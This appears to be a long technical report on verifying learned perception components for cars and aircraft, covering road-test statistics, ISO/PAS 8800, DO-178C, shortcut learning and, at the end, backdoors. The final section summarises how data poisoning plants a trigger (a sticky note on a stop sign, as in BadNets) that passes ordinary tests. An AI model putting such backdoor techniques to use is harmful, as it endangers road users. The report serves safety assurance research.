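The third assumption is the most awkward for learned components, because developers improve them by retraining. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives for a month, or 300,000 hours, without a failure. That supports a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The developer then retrains the network on the new images and installs it in every car, but the new version has no driving hours behind it. If this happens every month, no version accumulates enough hours to support a rate lower than 10⁻⁵, even if the fleet drives for decades without a failure.

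Treating all the versions as one system assumes that retraining never makes anything worse. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative.

A serious failure during the test leads to the same difficulty, because the developer has to change the system and the changed system needs a new test. With hand-written code, an engineer can show that the correction affects only a few lines and argue that most of the old evidence still applies. No comparable argument exists for a network whose weights have all changed slightly.

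Recordings offer a partial solution. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it is common practice to store the sensor data from test drives and replay it through each new version of the software. This works fairly well for false braking, since a new detector can process 30 million recorded hours without anybody driving them again. But the replay has to be a valid simulation of the car, and the recordings lose much of their value when the camera changes, because resolution and mounting position affect detection. Old recordings also slowly go out of date as traffic changes.

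Testing the detector also conflicts with improving it. The most useful images in the recordings are those the detector got wrong, and developers will want to train on them. Once they do, the next version's success on those images shows little about how it handles new ones. The safety method that Borg and colleagues followed for their simulated braking system requires verification data that has not influenced training in any way. A developer who follows that rule has to leave some known failures out of training or collect new test data after each round of training.

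### What road mileage can bound

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies the same arithmetic to traffic deaths per mile. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Putze and colleagues also treat it as well known that mileage alone can't feasibly establish such limits for automated driving.

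Minor crashes and injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so a large driverless fleet provides enough data to estimate their rates far sooner. Comparing those rates with human drivers' rates on the same kinds of road can be strong evidence about average safety. But the comparison covers the whole vehicle, including its other sensors, its maps and its driving style. A car that drives cautiously may have few crashes even if its camera network relies on the wrong features.

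The average miss rate can also be low when the system always fails on one group. Suppose fleet testing has shown that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. If 1 in 20,000 of the pedestrians it meets uses a wheelchair, the detector could miss every wheelchair user and still stay within that limit. To bound the miss rate for wheelchair users at 1 in 1,000, testers must first decide to count them separately. They then need about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users, which at this frequency means meeting about 60 million pedestrians.

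Failure-free test mileage puts no upper limit on the failure rate in conditions that never came up during it. If a behaviour needs a rare combination, such as fog, a fallen cyclist and oncoming headlights, a clean record shows only that the combination and the failure rarely occur together. That is enough for an argument about average risk, but it helps very little against a trigger planted on purpose, which can be absent from every test drive and become common once an attacker chooses to use it.

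For emergency braking, uneventful hours are also weaker evidence about missed pedestrians than about false braking. Everyone in the car notices false braking, but a missed pedestrian usually goes unnoticed because an attentive driver has already slowed down and the system would not have needed to act. Thirty million uneventful hours are therefore good evidence that false braking is rare, but they may contain only a few thousand occasions when a miss would have mattered.

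### Can other evidence replace the driving?

One reply is to split the rate into parts that are easier to estimate. In an example from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues describe, a late or missed detection can cause a collision only when there is an object to hit, so

rate of hazardous misses = rate of dangerous encounters × probability of a miss in each

Suppose the acceptable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and traffic data shows that a pedestrian is in serious danger from the car no more than once per 10,000 hours. The detector may then miss at most 1 in 1,000 such pedestrians. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 encounters without a miss, which is far more practical than 30 million hours. If the traffic estimate also has 97.5% confidence, the combined confidence is at least 95%. The calculation holds only if the test encounters resemble the ones on the road. If the team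 stages them all at zebra crossings, the detector will pass, but the result won't show how often it misses people elsewhere.

Simulation can provide the encounters cheaply and without danger. But Betschinske and colleagues judge that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are still not accurate enough to replace road tests, and small errors in them can affect the results significantly. Borg and colleagues found that training on simulator images especially limited the validity of their negative examples, the pictures without a pedestrian. Real streets contain many more things that look a little like people than anyone has modelled. Test tracks let engineers repeat a rare event with real sensors, but the surroundings are much simpler than a street.

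Scenario-based testing tries to connect such tests to risk on the road. Testers list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how many times per hour the car meets each one, and measure how often it fails in each. The expected rate of failure is then

rate = (frequency of scenario 1 × failure probability in scenario 1) + (the same for scenario 2) + …

This focuses testing effort where it matters, and it is probably the most promising way to investigate known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, the formula has a serious gap, because a scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the total. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how much of the scenario space is enough. They also point out that testers try only some values of each parameter, such as pedestrians at 20 and 30 metres, and assume that the car behaves similarly in between. Research has shown that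 this assumption doesn't hold in general. For example, the four-neuron network gave correct answers at 1 and 6 but a wrong one at 4.

Engineers can also study near misses. They measure how close the car came to a collision or to false braking, then extrapolate from the most extreme values to estimate how often the event itself would happen. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, this method predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than waiting for failures, but the results depended heavily on the measure of closeness. A network that relies on zebra stripes may also produce no near misses before it fails, since its scores can be high and steady at every crossing until the car reaches a street without one.

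Redundant components can further reduce the testing needed. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse obstacle detection for driverless freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They calculate that three camera-based subsystems, each with two channels, can keep the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The train proceeds normally only if all three subsystems agree that the track is clear. If each independently missed 1 obstacle in 200, all three would miss only 1 in 8 million.

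This result depends on the subsystems failing independently, but networks that learned from similar images tend to make similar mistakes. A train can also respond safely to a disagreement between subsystems by slowing down, whereas a car that brakes hard at every disagreement creates the other hazard.

Bayesian methods let a developer count evidence from before the test, and ISO 21448 explicitly permits using knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes. The developer starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, a test without failures must again last 3/r. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to low rates, reduces this to about 1.9/r without any new evidence about the car.

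A more informative prior reduces the required testing further. If experience with an earlier model counts as h hours of driving without a failure, the new test needs only 3/r − h hours. With h at 20 million, a target of r = 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 10 million hours instead of 30 million. But Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for deciding how much an older network's record should count after retraining, and they recommend the neutral prior until there is one. A prior for hand-written software can also include some probability that the software has no faults at all, which is ruled out for a detector with known misses.

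None of the approaches that Betschinske and colleagues examined could fully replace road testing, but they can be combined. Burton argues that measured failure rates will typically need support from other evidence about the network's weaknesses. Confidence in an argument that combines several uncertain pieces of evidence is harder to express as a single percentage.

### Monitoring after release

Customers' cars are the cheapest source of driving hours. If a carmaker sells a million cars and each is driven 300 hours a year, they cover 30 million hours in about five weeks. ISO 21448 requires the developer to set up a field monitoring process before release, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how problems found in use are fed back into the analysis. A car could record what happened before each emergency braking, or whenever the driver unexpectedly took over.

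Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' cars can represent real traffic well enough. They list obstacles including storage, the cost of sending data over a wireless link, and privacy. The choice of what to record also matters, because a log of detections won't include the people the detector missed. To find those misses, the carmaker would have to save the images whenever a driver braked hard and the detector had found no one, and then pay people to look at them.

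Monitoring of this kind can correct an overly optimistic estimate and reveal triggering conditions that analysts did not foresee. But it starts only once the cars are on public roads, so pedestrians crossing in front of them during those first five weeks are part of the test.

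## What do the standards written for learned components require?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give developers no method for finding unrequired behaviour in a trained network. In December 2024, ISO published a document that deals directly with AI components. Aviation regulators and standards bodies have been working on the same problem, because airborne software must already meet a certification objective on unintended behaviour.

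### An argument for each project

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related vehicle systems that use AI. (A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.) It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also applies to systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The document covers machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the family that includes the pedestrian detector.

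In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would make the residual risk acceptably low, because AI has so many applications and the technology changes so quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, which each project has to write for itself, instead of providing graded tables of methods like those in ISO 26262.

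*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains what each standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, its ordinary software, and any part of the AI system that is not a model. The pedestrian detector's weights therefore fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the code that resizes each camera image and the code that commands the brakes stay under ISO 26262.

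The evidence for the argument comes largely from "work products", the documents and components that a developer must produce in each phase. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from BSI, lists them:

| Phase | Work products |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space; AI safety requirements; known insufficiencies and the inputs where they occur |
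| Design | Architecture; development process; implemented component |
| Data | Dataset lifecycle and the evidence from each of its phases; dataset requirements; safety analyses of the dataset |
| Verification and validation | Verification report; integrated AI system; validation report |

ISO also gives guidance on categories of evidence and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, so a measured failure rate can be one part of the safety case. Another clause covers collecting field data after release, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and revalidating and reapproving a network after retraining. Even after reapproval, the new weights start with no driving hours.

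### From causes to requirements

ISO proposes a causal model of the errors that AI systems make. It follows a chain from cause to effect, groups root causes into classes and sorts errors by their effect on safety. For a detector with the zebra-crossing shortcut, the chain might run like this:

1. The training images show few pedestrians away from crossings.
2. Training produces weights that respond partly to the stripes.
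3. Somebody steps off the kerb where there are no stripes, and the network draws no box.
4. The car does not brake.

Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and choose measures that reduce risk. Here they could collect different images, change the training, or add a radar that finds people the camera network misses. The first two would address the shortcut itself, whereas the radar would only keep it from causing harm.

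When a test reveals an error, analysts estimate its effect on safety and look for the root cause, which Skoglund and colleagues say may lie in the safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. The analysts then define measures to prevent, detect or control the error. Because this procedure starts from an error, analysts cannot use it to find a shortcut that has not yet led to a wrong box.

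Developers can also start from the data. According to Hawkins, they must define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering to maintenance, and analyse the data for insufficiencies that could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies, and trace them to the AI safety requirements. Like Aravantinos and Diehl's domain coverage model, this analysis could reveal the shortage of pedestrians away from crossings, if the analyst thinks to count them. This is an advance on ISO 26262, whose clauses on code don't provide for such a check.

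*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several inputs to the safety requirements: the functional requirements, the safety requirements that system engineers allocate to the AI system, the definition of its input space, its desired safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation. Developers refine these into more specific requirements. Each refined requirement must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.

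Developers must also justify that the refined requirements are adequate. If the network meets a requirement only partly, or only for some inputs, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. Those engineers might respond to a detector's known misses by restricting the feature to daylight, for instance, but they can't compensate for a weakness that nobody has found.

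*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component. Developers are supposed to get those targets by following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper disputes that this works for level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but may ask a person to take over. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so following it won't correct a bad target.

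### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that finds traffic signs for an automated vehicle. The example shows one round of a process that would normally repeat many times, and it doesn't address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800.

It begins with an analysis of how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers turn this into a probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss and the car met 200 stop signs in that distance, for example, it could miss 1 in 200. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they next work out how often the network has to succeed frame by frame. The result is three safety requirements:

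- Within 80 metres, the network shall detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames.
- Where there is no stop sign, it shall correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, the limit on false signs would still allow about one every ten seconds, so the software that tracks objects over time has to filter them out. The limit on missed signs may not guarantee that the network detects each sign reliably. If 95% is an average over all frames, a network could meet it while never detecting one sign in twenty, perhaps because those signs have stickers on them. The same problem arises with a detector that misses the same person in every frame.

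Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that developers can test on images: the network's mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how many real signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit. The measure of fit is

intersection over union = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

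If a sign fills a 20-by-20-pixel box and the network's box is the same size but 4 pixels too far right, the boxes share 320 pixels and cover 480 in total, a ratio of 0.67. Hawkins says developers must justify the claim that the threshold of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements. A network can reach that score and still miss too many signs or produce too many false detections.

The score must also hold across a range of conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden by other objects. This gives 1,728 combinations.

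The data must meet five requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs that exist on British roads, and have boxes that enclose the whole sign even if part of it is hidden. The data must also include the same number of examples of each sign, and examples of every viable combination of conditions. The available data is about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team in the example removes signs that Britain doesn't use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and discards surplus speed-limit signs. Few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images. It uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and people check a random sample.

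The requirement for combinations is hard to meet. If all 1,728 combinations were viable, one image of each for all 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the original collection contains. The team would have to make many of these images artificially, and a network that does well on artificial rain may still fail in real rain.

To save time, training starts with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. But the data requirements apply to the images in the new project's datasets, and some of the network's behaviour may come from whatever images the truck's developers used. Tracing requirements to the new data does not account for that behaviour.

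The team trains many candidate networks and selects the one with the best balance between missed and false signs. People who took no part in development then assemble the verification data, including extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A tool called DeepCert shows that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.9 in artificial haze up to a level of 0.5. If the vehicle needs to handle thicker fog, the team has to improve the network or negotiate a restriction on where the vehicle may operate.

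### What replaces the coverage clause?

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification to provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements, and also evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". The wording about unintended functionality carries over from ISO 26262, so developers of neural networks have the same goal that ISO 26262 sets for a unit of code.

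In ISO 26262, structural coverage is the method most closely associated with showing that software has no unintended functionality. The verification requirements that Hawkins lists include no equivalent. They require test cases that adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. Testers derive these cases with methods that ISO 26262 already recommends: analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values, and using experience to guess where errors may be.

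In effect, coverage of the requirements and the data replaces coverage of the program's structure. A tester can find that no image shows a damaged sign in heavy rain, and add one. But most of these methods start from a requirement or a list of conditions. Only error guessing can directly target behaviour that nobody specified, and it requires a tester who suspects that behaviour.

In the traffic-sign example, all the verification Hawkins describes concerns the required score and how well it holds up in different conditions. He offers no separate evidence that unintended functionality is absent. Suppose most stop signs in the images stand next to a white line across the road, and the network has learned to rely on that line. None of the six listed conditions would vary the line.

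Some of the annexes address the problem more directly, but ISO marks them as informative, so a developer can conform without following them. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and Salay and Czarnecki undertook much the same task in 2018. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex tailors the system-level and software-level parts of ISO 26262.

Annex F covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks. This matters because ISO 26262 sets its goal about unintended functionality for each software unit, and each unit needs its own specification. If the whole detector is one unit, testers can compare it with the requirement to find pedestrians. Treating each layer as a unit gives them smaller pieces to test, but no engineer has specified what an individual layer should do.

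Annex G lists measures for designing and training AI systems. In the draft, these include both the verification of feature selection and the use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. These measures could help a developer look for a shortcut, if the maps are reliable.

### Technology classes and the next editions

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry. The report classifies each use of AI by usage level, which depends on the AI's task, and by technology class, which depends on how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe. In Class I, existing standards are sufficient, and ISO gives the example of AI technology for which following ISO 26262 is enough. In Class II, existing standards fall short, but developers can identify additional methods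 that provide the missing evidence. In Class III, no such methods are available.

A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in Class I. The pedestrian detector belongs in Class II or Class III, depending on whether any available method can provide evidence about unintended behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the classes explicitly, so a developer can follow it without stating which one applies. That seems a missed opportunity, since classifying the detector would require the developer to say whether such a method is available.

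ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. ISO refers to it for vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Emergency braking in a car with a human driver is not automated driving in this sense, so the pedestrian detector would depend mainly on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

A full International Standard is at an early stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, both became registered projects on 7 October 2026. Part 2 had still been a preliminary proposal in March. It will contain requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for machine learning, so the first two parts are unlikely to contain detailed rules for neural networks. A technical report on use cases is also in preparation,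 and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists its start date as 2 June 2026.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along but not close to publication. ISO closed the comment period on a working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, on 3 March 2026. Committee and public drafts normally follow a working draft, so developers will have to rely on the 2018 edition for some time.

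### Why aviation's rules for code do not fit a network

*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, an abstract for a talk at the 2022 High Confidence Software and Systems Conference, says that an important certification objective for airborne software is to demonstrate the absence of unintended behaviour. This is harder for a learned system, because unintended behaviour may come from the training data rather than from particular lines of code.

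DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets objectives for five levels of software, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) goes through these objectives for a neural network that does not keep learning in flight.

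DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. Learned components fail this requirement first because, as under ISO 26262, nobody can link a trained weight to a function.

A neural network easily meets the objectives for structural coverage because one input runs nearly all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the coverage result is unrepresentative and that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functionality.

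DO-178C also has a category for parameter files, such as configuration tables, which change what software does without changing the program. Weights seem to fit this category well. If developers classify them this way, they must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network. The rule is useful because it stops developers from treating the weights as mere data and leaving their effects unexamined.

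### Certification at the lowest levels

Despite these obstacles, Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet every applicable objective at Level D, the lowest level at which software can affect safety. They train the network as part of system development. The trained network then counts as low-level software requirements, from which programmers write the code that runs in the aircraft.

At Levels A to C, developers would have to review those low-level requirements and measure structural coverage. Neither objective applies at Level D, where developers test the finished component against ordinary written requirements, such as the share of signs it must find, and review whether the tests cover those requirements.

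The argument is sound because Level D leaves out the objectives that the network can't meaningfully meet, including the coverage analysis that might reveal unintended functionality in ordinary code. Compliance at this level therefore provides very little evidence that such functionality is absent. It reflects a judgement that the consequences of a failure would be minor.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried the method on a network that recognises signs beside runways and taxiways. They describe three uses for it:

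| Use | Level |
|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them | D |
| Warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if there is no reaction | C |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft on the ground | B or A |

About 1,000 images were generated in a flight simulator, using four airports, and 500 were kept. Of these, 55% were used for training, 15% for validation and 30%, or 150 images, for testing. About 50 real images, mainly from cockpit videos on YouTube, were also labelled. The network was required to reach an average precision above 95%, and it exceeded 99% on the combined real and synthetic test set.

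Early versions failed more often, and the team traced most failures to too few training images for a particular condition or to misplaced boxes in the synthetic data. The testers sorted their images into folders numbered by requirement, so reviewers could check that every requirement had a test. This restores part of traceability by linking requirements to images, but it does not show which weights implement each requirement.

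Dmitriev and colleagues present the real-world test as a demonstration of the concept, and it is too small to establish the required 95% on real images alone. Even if the network had made no errors on 50 independent images with one sign each, the result would only rule out error rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

All three uses rely on the same network. If it responds to the colour of the sky behind a sign, it does so whether a pilot hears the result or an autonomous aircraft acts on it. The network could therefore comply in one aircraft but not in another, depending on the consequences of a wrong answer.

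For Levels A to C, Dmitriev and colleagues left the main gaps open and listed measures they were still evaluating. These included combining dissimilar components so that each could have a lower level, neuron coverage, statistical testing of scenarios, and a monitor that flags inputs that produce neuron activations outside the range seen in normal tests. They acknowledged that the new coverage metrics needed further analysis before they could be assigned to particular levels.

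A later version, described in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), aimed at Level C by combining a protective architecture with assurance methods specific to machine learning. It needed the architecture to reduce how much the aircraft depends on the network, so that the developer could tolerate more uncertainty about what the network had learned.

### Innocuity and learning assurance

An alternative to DO-178C's list of objectives is a framework called the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give its three properties:

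- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

A component can satisfy innocuity and still have unintended functionality whose effects are acceptable. Innocuity is closer to the claim that a component poses no unreasonable risk than to the claim that it has no unintended functionality. An engineer could apply it directly to the braking software by finding the test-track routine, noting that no requirement specifies it, and asking what happens if it runs.

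The pedestrian detector has no such separate part. The weights that respond to zebra stripes may also help it recognise legs, so removing them could damage the required behaviour. An engineer would have to apply innocuity to the surplus behaviour rather than to a part, and would have to find that behaviour first. Intent is no easier to establish, because it requires a complete definition of the desired behaviour, and nobody has a complete definition of "pedestrian".

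Luettig and colleagues applied the framework to a system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers, with coloured LEDs as a test case. The system measures how voltage changes with current. One network checks whether the resulting curve resembles anything in the training data, and another classifies the type of LED. Mistaking an LED's colour would be a minor inconvenience, but treating some other device as an LED could cause a fire. Using the Overarching Properties, the team found several defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the safety argument if true. They still list how to mitigate unintended behaviour as an open research question.

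The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It extends the usual V-shaped development process into a W by adding a stage for learning in the middle. Developers manage and verify the data, train and verify the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. The extra stage is sensible because it separates errors in what the network learned from errors in the code that runs it.

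EASA also regards an estimate of the probability of failure as necessary but not sufficient, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). In the paper's example, a function that detects runways at Level C is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches. By the same arithmetic as for road testing, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure, and EASA would expect further evidence about the model.

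As of November 2024, when Luettig and colleagues published their review, the second version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning was under review. It set high-level objectives but lacked detailed guidelines for satisfying them. EASA planned to start with less critical and less autonomous systems and refine the guidance with experience. The FAA was working with individual applicants before writing guidance. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still developing a standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering). Its first version was to cover less critical uses of supervised learning, in which people label the training examples.

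### A better process with the central question still open

The new documents are an improvement on applying an unchanged ISO 26262 to a network. They require developers to examine the training data, record known weaknesses and explain why their methods are adequate. A team that did this conscientiously would probably discover some unintended behaviour it would otherwise have missed. These requirements would also make it harder for a developer to present full statement coverage of the inference code as evidence about the weights.

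But the argument from compliance needs methods that would very probably reveal any behaviour that no requirement calls for, and none of these documents identifies such a method for neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 still requires confidence that such behaviour is absent, but explicitly leaves each developer to find the evidence. Aviation's certified route at Level D does not have to meet this requirement, and the proposals for higher levels rely on techniques that researchers are still evaluating.

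A good argument for ISO's open requirement is that it lets developers adopt better methods as they appear. If ISO had required full neuron coverage as soon as researchers proposed it, developers would have spent years trying to reach a figure that later experiments did not support as a sign of good testing. The open requirement also resembles the National Research Council committee's 2007 recommendation for an explicit case about the software itself.

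The same openness makes a claim of compliance less informative on its own. One company could support its confidence with a systematic search for shortcuts, another with a good average score and a paragraph of reasoning, and both might persuade their reviewers. Guidance written for machine learning in general also may not cover new kinds of model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

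A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector sold as conforming to ISO/PAS 8800 should therefore ask to see the verification report, especially the evidence the supplier offered that the detector has no unintended functionality.

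## Can a learned shortcut or a hidden trigger pass every required check?

A supplier's verification report for a pedestrian detector can be honest and complete even if the detector does things no requirement calls for. The hardest of these behaviours to find are shortcuts, which training produces by accident, and backdoors, which someone plants on purpose. A network with either can score well on every test image.

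### Why training produces shortcuts

Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and nothing in the loss separates the zebra stripes from the person standing on them.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe many failures of this kind as shortcut learning. In one case, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

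Geirhos and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Each training example pushes up the network's score for the right answer with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. An undecided network has p = 0.5, so the push is 0.5. Once the stripes have raised p to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the image does very little to make the network learn about legs and arms.

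Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. The researchers examined two models that classify the objects in a public collection of 9,963 photographs, using a method that divides a model's output among the image's pixels in shares that add up to the output.

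The first was an older kind of image classifier, not a neural network. It recognised horses very accurately, but for many pictures its answer depended on pixels in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there that nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The second model, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and its rider, as it should. But it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. People had already looked through the pixel maps for all the classes without noticing this shortcut. It was found only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

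### Why an ordinary test set hides them

Developers usually shuffle their images, train on most of them and test on the rest, so the test images have the same accidental patterns as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

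A short inequality shows how little such a test can reveal. Compare a network that follows the intended rule with one that follows the shortcut:

|error rate of shortcut − error rate of intended rule| ≤ P(the two rules give different answers)

The probability is over images like those in the test set. If the two rules disagree on 1 test image in 1,000, their error rates on the test set differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the rules disagree about nearly everyone on a street without crossings. Testing on ten times as many images collected in the same way only measures that small difference more precisely.

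A test set from elsewhere can separate the rules if the misleading pattern is missing there, but it may not be. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that when a feature accompanies the true cause in every environment, training-data statistics alone can't distinguish the two. The zebra-crossing shortcut is an easier case, because people also cross away from zebra crossings, and a team that thinks of this can photograph them.

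### Shortcuts in recent models

Object detectors still depend heavily on the background. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including a recent YOLO model. They replaced everything around the object in single-object photographs with a different natural scene. The object itself looked the same, but the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

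The YOLO model's misses rose by 159%, but it kept about 93% of its average precision. In Hawkins's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, the network has to reach a score of the same kind, so a detector could stay close to its target while missing far more objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Lowering the confidence threshold may not help much, since the detectors mostly failed to propose any box for the objects they missed.

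Pasted objects can look unnatural, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in unaltered photographs. The photographs show everyday scenes rather than traffic, so the percentages don't apply to driving. The researchers tried to reduce this dependence by training on images with altered surroundings, which improved results on both the altered and the original test images.

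*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a typical shortcut in medical imaging, in which models detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that often appears in positive cases. Because the drain is part of the treatment, such a model works best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) blacked out parts of chest X-rays. It scored models by the probability that they rank a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Models trained and tested with a box covering the lungs scored at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Models trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. Some of this performance may come from useful signs just outside the lungs rather than from shortcuts. On photographs of the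 eye, a glaucoma model scored only 0.58 without the region that doctors examine. How far a model relies on shortcuts evidently depends on the data, so a developer can't assume that the reliance is either heavy or negligible.

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a system that plans a car's path after replacing its camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This information could describe the road but not the traffic. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1. The system still received the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, and it drove more cautiously. On two other benchmarks, the scores fell much further.

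The experiment shows that a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that planners with cameras respond to the traffic, although it doesn't show that they ignore it. A safety case that cites a benchmark score should therefore include the score a system could get without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Behaviour that somebody plants

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding or altering training examples (data poisoning), or by tampering with the training process or the finished weights.

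*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on a detector for American traffic signs. They made three backdoored versions, each with a different trigger about the size of a sticky note. These versions misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. On images without the trigger, their average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

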